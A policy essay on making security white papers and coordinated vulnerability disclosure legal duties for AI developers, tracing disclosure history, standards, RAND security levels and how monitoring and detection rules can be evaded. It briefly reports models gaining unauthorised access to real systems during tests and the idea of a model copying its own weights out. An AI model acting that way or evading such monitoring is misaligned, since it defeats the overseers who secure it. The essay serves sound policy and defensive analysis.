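# Security White Papers and Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure as Legal Duties for AI Developers

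## How software vulnerabilities came to be disclosed

A law could place two security duties on AI developers. One is to publish a security white paper, which sets out what the developer protects, against whom, by what measures and with what outside checks. The other is to run a public process in which outsiders report vulnerabilities (weaknesses someone could use to break a system's security), the developer fixes them, and the public then learns what was wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already take such reports in some form. Whether either duty should be law is an open question, and much of the evidence on it comes from outside AI. Software companies have about thirty years of experience with such processes, according to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), and for most of that time no law required companies to run them.

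### One flaw, from report to advisory

Curl is a free program and code library for moving data across networks. On May 6, 2026, Andrew Nesbitt reported a logic flaw to the project. The flaw affected people who used curl for unencrypted mail, file or directory transfers. The advisory (curl, 2026) credits "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)". Mythos is an AI model made by Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much of the finding was Nesbitt's.

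The usual terms for the roles in a disclosure come from *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since its founding in 1988. Nesbitt was the reporter, and perhaps also the finder, which CERT/CC lists as a separate role. The curl project was the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, paid or not. Everyone who runs curl and has to install the fix is a deployer.

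The vendor then validates the report by checking that the problem is real and deciding how urgent it is. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the severity rating also determines how secretly the team works. For a high or critical flaw, the developers write the fix in a private copy of the code that only they and the reporter can access. They merge fixes for low or medium flaws into the public code through the normal process, before the release that delivers them to users. In this case, Stefan Eissing wrote the patch.

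The team also drafts an advisory, the public notice that explains the flaw, its impact, the affected versions and the remedy. It requests a number for the flaw from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that dates from 1999 and that the MITRE Corporation manages. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts that the catalogue's creators wanted a single standard name for every known vulnerability. MITRE authorises other organisations to issue numbers within their own field and settles disputes. A CVE record can be very short. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), which covers a different curl flaw from the same June release, consists mainly of a one-line summary (a password leak), a paragraph of description and a code for the type of weakness, here insufficiently protected credentials. A standard naming scheme for products lets a company check quickly whether it runs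 anything affected by a recorded flaw.

On June 17 the curl team alerted a mailing list for Linux distributors, who repackage curl for their own users. On June 24 it released the fixed version and the advisory together, 49 days after the report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, says the last step is to send announcements to the project's own mailing lists and to a wider one for open-source security.

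Those 49 days were the embargo, the period in which the people who know about a vulnerability agree to keep it private while the vendor fixes it. Reporting a vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC stresses that CVD is a process, not an event. The June 24 publication illustrates this, because it did not protect anyone who had yet to install the new version.

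One team maintains curl, so reporting a flaw in it is simple. When many companies' products share the same flaw, a third party, called the coordinator, has to find all the companies, pass on the report and get them to agree on a disclosure date. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every party that joins and every week that passes. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, does not share its reports with third parties by default because it had seen such sharing lead to a higher risk of leaks and to slower patches (Project Zero, 2019).

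### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

In the early 1990s, details of software flaws circulated on closed mailing lists and in academic papers. The accepted practice for an outsider who found a flaw was to tell the vendor and wait.

Full disclosure was a response to the "quiet" approach of reporting flaws privately to the vendor. Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, let its members publish the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the practice. Rauch argued that the quiet approach assumed the honest reporter was the first to find the flaw, when attackers had sometimes known about it for months or years. Even when the reporter was first, attacks often appeared after the vendor was notified but before it released a patch. Both arguments assume that people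 can find the same flaw independently, in which case secrecy protects users only until someone else finds it.

Critics answered that overworked administrators could not keep up with the flow of reports, and that the lists gave dangerous code to people who would misuse it. Rauch's evidence against them was thin. A published attack on the IIS web server had left millions of machines open and relatively few had suffered, but Rauch conceded that it was hard to say what would have happened if the details had stayed private. In practice the two sides disagreed less than the quarrel suggests, because Bugtraq encouraged its posters to tell the vendor first. Nobody had settled how long the vendor should have before the details were published.

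In 2000 a hacker under the name "rain forest puppy" proposed a disclosure policy called RFPolicy. Vendors had five working days to reply to a vulnerability report. The reporter should publish if the vendor didn't reply in that time, but could choose to wait if the two were still talking. Only peer pressure enforced the policy. For example, one Bugtraq poster quoted it to criticize a researcher who had given Microsoft four days to fix a problem.

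CERT/CC (2000) then adopted a deadline as institutional policy. From October 9 of that year, it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Active exploitation could shorten the period, and a flaw that required changes to a technical standard could lengthen it. CERT/CC thought 45 days was already tough for a large organisation and saw no benefit in a shorter deadline. It defended publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that, without a responsible outlet, people who found vulnerabilities often felt they had to go public to make the vendor act. Its one concession to critics was that it would not distribute exploits, the working code for an attack.

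The compromise took time to gain acceptance. Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked open publication in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, told SecurityFocus that plans to limit what researchers released amounted to an "information cartel" that helped vendors look better to their customers. A February 2002 draft standard by Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal drew little enthusiasm, according to SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure*.

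Google's researchers spent over a decade letting vendors choose when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so Project Zero, a Google team, gave vendors a fixed deadline of 90 days. By its count of July 2025, it had made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown got 216 days. Project Zero now also publishes its deadlines. The list in its *Reporting Transparency* includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

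The term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" has two meanings. Project Zero used it for the older model in which the vendor always sets the disclosure date, and offered its own deadline as the alternative. Others use it for the whole practice, including disclosure with deadlines. A bill that uses the term without defining it may therefore be read either way.

The 90-day deadline is now being shortened. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will publish bugs 60 days after reporting them from February 2027, and 30 days after from January 2028. The deadlines are shrinking because AI models have made attackers more likely to find the same bug during the embargo, and because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The change is gradual because vendors warned that an abrupt cut would expose users to unfixed bugs, lead vendors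 to fix less severe flaws before worse ones that had no deadline, and tempt companies that could not keep up to stop trying. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for cutting its own deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45, depending on severity, from January 2027.

### What the international standards require

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, formalize the practice. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (current edition 2018), covers how vendors receive outside reports and publish advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the work in between, from verifying a report to building and releasing the fix.

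ISO/IEC 29147 requires little of a vendor's published disclosure policy. In the 2018 edition from BSI, the UK's standards body, the only required element is a preferred way to contact the vendor. The standard recommends that the policy also cover scope, secure channels, credit for reporters and what reply they can expect. Legal considerations and the disclosure timeline are optional, though they matter most to a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a vendor's silence. A statute that merely referred to ISO/IEC 29147 would therefore secure a working address for reports and some process for handling them, but no deadline and no protection for the people who submit them.

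Both texts may soon change. ISO confirmed 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision. The working draft that will replace 30111 is titled *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, which suggests the two could merge.

### Policies, bounties and incident reports

A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's public statement of how to report a vulnerability, what is in scope and what the reporter can expect. The better policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that AI researchers want a safe harbour because terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, terms which, read broadly, cover much ordinary security testing.

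A bug bounty pays for valid reports, often on stricter terms than a disclosure policy, with which people confuse it. The curl project had paid for reports since April 2019 and stopped on January 31, 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project had concluded that the money gave people too strong a reason to invent problems in bad faith. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice, which adds that valid reports are still welcome. By March 1, curl was accepting unpaid reports on HackerOne, a commercial platform it had briefly left, according to *curl security moves again* (2026) on Stenberg's blog. A law can require a disclosure policy without requiring anyone to pay for reports, and curl's experience is a reason to keep the two separate.

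*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to one. An outsider usually sends a vulnerability report to the company, ideally before anyone is harmed. An incident report, in the sense that matters for legislation, usually goes from the company to an authority after the incident. A duty to report incidents therefore does not give outsiders a contact for reporting vulnerabilities. The two kinds of report overlap when an attacker is already exploiting a vulnerability. CERT/CC treats evidence of exploitation as a strong reason to publish sooner, and Google shortens its deadline to seven days.

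### How a practice becomes compulsory

Most of what curl did in May and June 2026 followed its own policy and the habits of its field. Cattell and colleagues list several ways in which governments have hardened those habits into obligations. The plainest is a statute, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which binds software manufacturers whether they like it or not. A government can also act as a customer and make a disclosure policy a condition of purchase, as the United States does with many federal IT contractors. That costs legislators less political effort, but a firm with no public contracts can ignore it. Or an authority can issue a binding directive to bodies under its command, the route by which US civilian agencies came to have disclosure policies. (An EU directive, such as NIS 2 on critical infrastructure, is something else: a law that member states must write into their own.)

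A voluntary standard or code can also gain force less visibly, when a law relies on it. For example, a law might require "appropriate" measures, and the regulator might treat anyone who follows the standard as having taken them. Official guidance can have a similar effect. The US Food and Drug Administration included CVD in its guidance on medical devices, and a manufacturer that needs the agency's approval has good reason to treat that guidance as mandatory.

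Whether a deadline is written into a statute or left to a standard affects how soon it becomes outdated. A statute that set a 90-day deadline in 2025 would, by 2028, give vendors three times as long as Project Zero does. Standards should be easier to update, though the current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 is eight years old.

### What an AI developer has to secure

An AI developer has to protect everything an ordinary software company does: its code, servers, staff accounts and customer data. CERT/CC adds problems that arise from training algorithms, training data, the models themselves and how companies distribute and deploy them. The most valuable asset is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it has the model, which no patch can reverse. The deployed product also needs protection, including against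 inputs that bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) and instructions hidden in the material it processes (prompt injection). CVD works better for some of these assets than for others. Outsiders can probe a public chatbot or website and report what they find, but they cannot lawfully test the security of the weights without an invitation, so they will seldom report weaknesses there. The public has to rely mostly on the developer for information about that part of its security.

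## What a security white paper would have to contain

AI companies have no settled format for a security white paper, but other parts of the computer industry have some that come close.

Large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google publish papers that describe their defences layer by layer, from the guards at the data centre to the encryption of customers' files. These papers are meant to persuade customers to hand over their data, so readers learn a lot about the design but little about its weaknesses.

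Apple's security guide to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, offers more to a sceptical reader. Apple publishes the software these servers run, and an iPhone will send data only to a server whose software appears in a public log, so outside researchers can test Apple's central promise. The same method wouldn't work for model weights, because inspecting published software can't rule out that someone has copied a file.

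In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls meet a set of security criteria. A "Type 2" report also covers how those controls worked over several months. The company decides which systems the audit covers, so an audit of its chatbot service may leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards. That is weaker than saying an auditor had examined the protection of the weights and found it sound.

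An AI white paper would have to combine these approaches, covering the assets, attackers, controls and outside checks. It would also have to describe the remaining gaps and any changes since the last version.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives the reasons for protecting the weights first. They combine the data, algorithms and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also hard to protect because, unlike a cryptocurrency reserve, they can't be kept offline if people are to use the model, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out.

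The other assets face different dangers. Much training data comes from public sources, so tampering is often a bigger worry than theft. The danger to user data is exposure. Source code can reveal a model's design, and a hidden change to it could open a path to the weights.

Developers also own a less tangible asset, the know-how that makes training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that such an insight can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These leaks matter because better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The study suggests that a company might reasonably set a high security target for its weights and a lower one for its know-how. A white paper should therefore give a target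 for each asset, because a single overall figure would hide the difference.

A target also has to specify which attackers the protections should stop. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, must define a "Security Goal". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires this goal to specify those attackers, including company insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state.

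Anthropic's documents show how wording can change what a security claim covers. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections Anthropic applies to its more capable models. In February 2026 the company described it as covering non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". A footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access, although most readers would take the quoted phrase to mean employees without much technical skill. Sophisticated insiders are those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request time-limited access. Under that definition, ASL-3 does not cover even a clumsy attempt by an employee whose job allows such a request.

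According to Anthropic's version history (2026), its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025, when an amended footnote widened the exclusion. That same month, the company put ASL-3 into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

### RAND's levels as a way to state a target

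RAND's five security levels offer a common scale for such targets. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then compiled 38 routes for stealing weights. The routes fall into nine groups, which range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. For each class of attacker, experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND treated a route as feasible if it scored above 1, and assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attackers could feasibly use the route it protects against. RAND interviewed 32 experts in all and adjusted the resulting lists in repeated consultations.

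Each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory outside reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
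| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Processors that shield weights in use, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

A developer can state a target on this scale in one line. In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the imaginary developer commits to SL3 before it develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A reader can look up which attackers SL3 is meant to stop and which controls it involves.

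RAND did not design the levels as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Specialists would therefore dispute a company's claim to meet SL4 even if it had every listed control in place. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

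Strong security in one place does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent encryption, for example, is little use if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine. A developer could therefore go through the 38 routes and record how well it defends against each. The full record would be too useful to attackers to publish, but the public would learn more from a summary for each of the nine groups of routes than from a single security level.

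### Appendix 4 as a checklist

Appendix 4 of the EU code is a good starting list of controls because it pairs each objective with a specific measure. A developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but it then has to justify the choice in its Model Report, which it submits to the EU's AI Office and does not have to publish in full.

The appendix begins with measures that any careful company would take: multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on removable drives and regular software updates. A white paper could cover these in a page and refer to an audit for the rest.

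The measures for unreleased weights are more specific. The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, and receives an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, to at least 256-bit strength, and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain them. Where appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read. It restricts data centre access to staff who need it and regularly inspects the sites for intruders and unauthorised devices. The register matters most for a white paper, because a company cannot truthfully say that it encrypts every copy unless it knows where they all are.

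Another group of measures covers interfaces, the software through which people and programs use the weights. The developer authorises only the people and software that need access, and reviews those authorisations at least every six months. A security team checks the interface code for weaknesses, or the developer relies on automated reviews as strict as any it uses for other sensitive code. The developer also limits how fast data can leave. A white paper could report how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface, and whether that number has risen or fallen.

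The measures against insiders include background checks, training in how to spot and report threats, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The European Commission also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might sabotage work or copy its own weights out of the company. The listed defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model's code can reach.

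Such isolation has already failed, though no weights were stolen. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. A white paper that described only the sandboxes on the developer's premises would have omitted that environment.

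The final group of measures covers assurance, meaning evidence that the other measures work. It includes independent security reviews, frequent red-teaming (staged attacks by people working for the company), bug bounties, integrity tests of staff, monitoring software and a team that responds to its alerts. It also includes a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems, but doesn't require the company to fix them by a deadline or publish them.

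Appendix 4 is incomplete as a checklist for a white paper. It has no measure specific to user data and deals with training data only in connection with tampering. A white paper would need separate passages on customers' data and on the company's know-how. The security commitments also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, and they end once a developer releases the weights.

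Even so, the list in Appendix 4 makes omissions visible. In February 2026 Anthropic described ten "notable" controls on its weights, including a second employee's approval for access, hardware login keys and a rule that only approved software can run on staff devices. The ten do not include encryption of stored weights, a register of copies or confidential computing. Anthropic may well use all three, since it did not present the ten as a complete list. If it had answered Appendix 4 item by item, readers would know whether it does.

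### One control, written three ways

How a company words a control matters as much as which controls it lists. Encryption of stored weights is a good example, because nearly every developer would claim to use it. An imaginary developer might write:

> We protect our model weights with industry-leading encryption.

Nobody could show this to be false. It would arguably be true of a company that encrypted one copy and left ten others open. The same developer could instead write:

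> We encrypt every stored copy of our unreleased models' weights with 256-bit keys, which we keep in dedicated security hardware. Two employees must approve the release of a key. In September an outside firm compared our register of copies with our storage systems. It found two unencrypted test copies, which we have deleted. Encryption at rest does not protect the weights while a model is running.

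This version covers a definite set of files and states a standard, a check and a limit. A single unencrypted copy, or a key released on one person's approval, would prove it false. An attacker gains very little from it, because any competent thief would expect encryption and the 256-bit figure appears in the EU code.

The developer could also go too far:

> The keys for the copy at our northern site are on the older of our two key servers. Any two of the five engineers listed below can release them. The site will get its new monitoring system in March.

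A thief could use the extra details to learn where to go, whom to bribe or deceive, and how long the opportunity will last. Customers and legislators don't need them. A company can often publish how strong a protection is without giving the particular places, people and dates that would help someone get around it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders, according to its policy page. Knowing that decoys exist might make a thief hesitate, but the decoys would be useless if the thief knew which files were fake.

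Anthropic's ten controls vary widely by this standard. One requires staff with privileged cloud access to log in again every hour, which an auditor could confirm in an afternoon. Another limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that stealing several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice, but Anthropic doesn't say what the limit is. How much the control helps depends on that figure, since copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Without revealing the limit itself, the company could state the minimum number of days a thief would need to copy its smallest protected model. Publishing that minimum would help inform a disagreement among RAND's experts, some of whom considered such limits an extremely useful defence, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate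 work.

### Outside tests, known gaps and past versions

An entry on outside testing should cover who did the test, how long it took, what the testers could see, what they found and what remains unfixed. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, contains a good example, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Disclosing that the fixes are incomplete is unflattering to Anthropic, which is a reason to believe it. Under the EU code, developers attach any available reports from outside security reviewers to their Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the reviewers control the publication of their own findings.

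Known gaps are the part that a company has most reason to leave out, but the August report includes several. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the weights. Anthropic also conceded that ASL-3 cannot stop sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer can currently stop them. It redacted caveats on six of the ten weight-security controls without identifying the six.

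A white paper also needs a record of its own changes. Developers that sign the EU code include a changelog in each updated Model Report, with a version number, a date and the reasons for each change. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The company's page of past versions has marked-up comparisons for most updates. Without such a record, few readers would have noticed that a changed footnote had removed a group of insiders from the promise.

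### What the companies publish now

Anthropic describes its security across at least three documents. The controls that protect model weights are in an appendix to its risk report, and the rules for redaction and outside review are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law, also covers how it protects weights. The content is often specific, but no single white paper brings it together.

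OpenAI's 2024 post on secure infrastructure is mainly a research agenda for the industry. OpenAI proposed six measures, including graphics processors that would keep weights encrypted until they are loaded and would let only authorised processors decrypt them. It warned that the technology was new and its success far from certain. The post has much less on how OpenAI protected its weights at the time, though it lists ordinary controls, such as network monitoring, and refers to compliance reports and third-party audits.

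METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These policies mainly cover which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond, so weight security is one of several safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for particular dangerous capabilities. That gives outsiders a clear target, but recommending a level is not the same as claiming to have reached it. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework is vaguer. For the most dangerous category of model, Meta promises to limit access to a small number of experts and to protect against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. With those qualifications, an outsider could hardly ever show that Meta had broken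 its promise.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released the weights of its best-known models for anyone to download. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once the model is public, so a white paper from DeepSeek could cover theft of those models only briefly. It would still have to cover unreleased models, the data of users of the company's own chatbot, and how people can check that a model they download has not been altered.

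### Staff, inventories and testing

Checking that a white paper is accurate takes much more work than writing it. The developer needs up-to-date lists of the copies of its model weights, the people and programs that can use them, and the software it runs. In 2024, Anthropic planned to build its software list by automated scanning, which is probably the only practical way for a company whose code changes every day.

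Inventories also have to include every route by which people reach a model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed the company's models and the services that offered them. By then, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for months on the traffic of contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A list of access routes and the safeguards active on each might have revealed the gap, which a list of models could not have done.

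The staffing requirements rise with the security level a developer is aiming for. At SL2, RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. SL3 requires staff with experience of well-resourced attackers who stay hidden in a network for long periods, and a well-funded outside team of elite testers with access to the company's designs and code. At SL4, the security team must be able to find unknown software flaws itself and to refuse to compromise on security when other parts of the company object.

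Security measures also restrict researchers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Protecting know-how is even more intrusive. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and they think some measures may need government help.

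Whether this burden is reasonable depends on how many companies carry it. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and the chapter lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. But the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the highest-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. A white paper duty tied to the same threshold would eventually reach companies without a security team able to do the work.

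## How much can be published, and who checks it

A law that requires a security white paper has to specify how much of the paper the public can read. It also has to account for the possibility that companies might be vague or untruthful when writing about themselves.

### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The argument for secrecy is that describing a defence can show attackers a weakness they would have missed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on software flaws spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after more limited disclosure. A white paper mostly describes protections, so this finding applies mainly to the part about known gaps.

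The argument for openness, like Rauch's defence of Bugtraq, starts from the possibility that attackers already know about a weakness. Bruce Schneier, who writes the blog Schneier on Security, replied in *Locks and Full Disclosure* to locksmiths who objected when a way to make master keys was published. Criminals had long shared such techniques, and in 1994 a thief used a home-made master key to steal $1.5 million in jewels from safe-deposit boxes. Schneier also argued that people cannot judge security measures that officials hide from them.

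*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, by the law professor Peter Swire, distinguishes companies' security reasons for secrecy from their competitive ones. A company might withhold a detail because it would help an intruder or because it would help a rival. A reader who sees only a redacted paragraph can't tell which reason applied.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

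In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". One reason for the principle is that an owner can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a leaked design may mean rebuilding every device that uses it. Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers, who should not build a defence that fails once outsiders understand it. It doesn't oblige anyone to publish.

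Swire wanted to know how far the principle applies outside cryptography, as he explained in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004). His answer, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: the code of widely used software |
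| **Attackers learn a lot** | Military: the position of traps around a base | Information sharing: details of a current attack, passed between trusted companies |

A disclosure helps defenders when it teaches them how to fix a weakness or alerts more of them to it. A white paper would also help overseers, as well as buyers, who could use it to compare companies. Swire allowed for some of these benefits in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, arguing that openness can push owners to improve their security and let others verify that they obey the law.

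Attackers learn more about a defence when they can attack it repeatedly, see how it responds and tell each other what they found. In Swire's example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it. A hidden camera, however, can record a hundred trespassers without them learning anything. Firewalls and mass-market software are like the pit. Attackers can probe them thousands of times with almost no effort, so secrecy about how they work protects them less over time.

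The model uses ratings of "high" and "low" instead of numbers, so two people can put the same fact in different cells. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), Adam Shostack objected that what attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that an owner who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that estimating it was often hard.

Another critic, Barry Fitzgerald, raised a point that matters more for AI developers. Open-source advocates want to see the code of programs that people receive, but they don't claim a right to inspect a company's private network. Most of the systems that protect model weights are private in this way, so accountability is a better argument for a white paper duty than the slogan "no security through obscurity", which supports the duty less than it first appears to.

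### Three details a company might publish

An encryption design belongs in the open-source cell. Attackers who steal an encrypted file can try to break it as often as they like, and they will probably guess that it uses a standard algorithm. Publication lets cryptographers object to a home-made cipher. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, too, defenders should publish the algorithm and key length and protect the keys. Swire allowed an exception in 2001 for the case where mathematicians learn to break the standard algorithms. Defenders would then have no strong design to rely on, and hiding a weak one would be more useful.

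A data-centre guard schedule belongs in the military cell. A break-in is expensive and an intruder may get only one attempt, so knowing when shifts change is valuable. Nobody outside the company could use the schedule to improve their own security. The company can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle by treating the schedule as the key, changing it often and making sure that a thief who obtained it would still face locked doors and alarms. Secrecy alone wouldn't protect a fixed rota well, because a patient observer could work it out from across the street. Irregular patrols would work like the pits of Swire's imaginary householder, who fills in old ones and digs new ones at random.

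It is harder to decide whether to publish detection rules, which tell monitoring software when to raise an alarm, for example when an account copies an unusual amount of data. Secrecy fails for firewalls because attackers can easily probe them. It works better for rules that trigger a silent alarm, which, like the hidden camera, gives intruders no sign of what they did to trigger it. If the rules were published, intruders could stay just below every threshold. Secrecy protects a rule less well if the rule visibly blocks the user, who can then vary the request until it goes through.

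Other developers would benefit a lot from good detection rules, so the list of rules fits the information-sharing cell, and companies could exchange rules privately. But by Kerckhoffs's standard, a detection system that became useless after a leak would be badly designed. The company should test the system against someone who has read the rules, and it could publish the result without the rules.

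### A different version for each reader

A single public document forces a company to make the same choice for every reader. Layered disclosure avoids this by giving the public a summary, the regulator a fuller version and an auditor the underlying evidence. For these three details, the layers might look like this:

| | Public summary | Regulator's version | Auditor's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
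| **Encryption** | Algorithm, key length, which copies it covers | How the company stores keys, which roles can release them, any exceptions | Register of copies, key-release logs, settings on the servers |
| **Guards** | Whether guards are always present, whether testers got in | Staffing and response times at each site | Rotas, gate logs, a site visit |
| **Detection rules** | Kinds of behaviour monitored, results of outside tests | Which routes of attack the rules don't yet cover | The rules, a sample of alerts and what staff did about them |

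Each layer adds a place where details can leak. A regulator's file on the weak points of several AI companies would be worth stealing, which is a reason for officials to read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices. Details can also get out through public-records requests. Legislators can exempt the files from these requests, but Swire worried in 2001 that one such proposed exemption would leave suppliers of weak security with too little reason to improve.

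Illinois provides for public disclosure and for fuller access by auditors, but for little in between. Under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers publish a safety framework, from which they may redact sensitive details, and the auditor sees the unredacted text. The state receives confidential summaries of some risk assessments, but it gets the audit report only with the company's redactions, even if officials ask for access. The state may therefore learn little more than the public does about the security of model weights. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, but its audit provisions don't require companies to hand them over.

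### What an outside audit involves

Layered disclosure controls who reads a security account, but the account may still be false. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which US authorities relied on organisations to assess their own compliance. In the early years of HIPAA, the health privacy law, the health department mainly used self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multi-factor login and handled vulnerabilities poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts.

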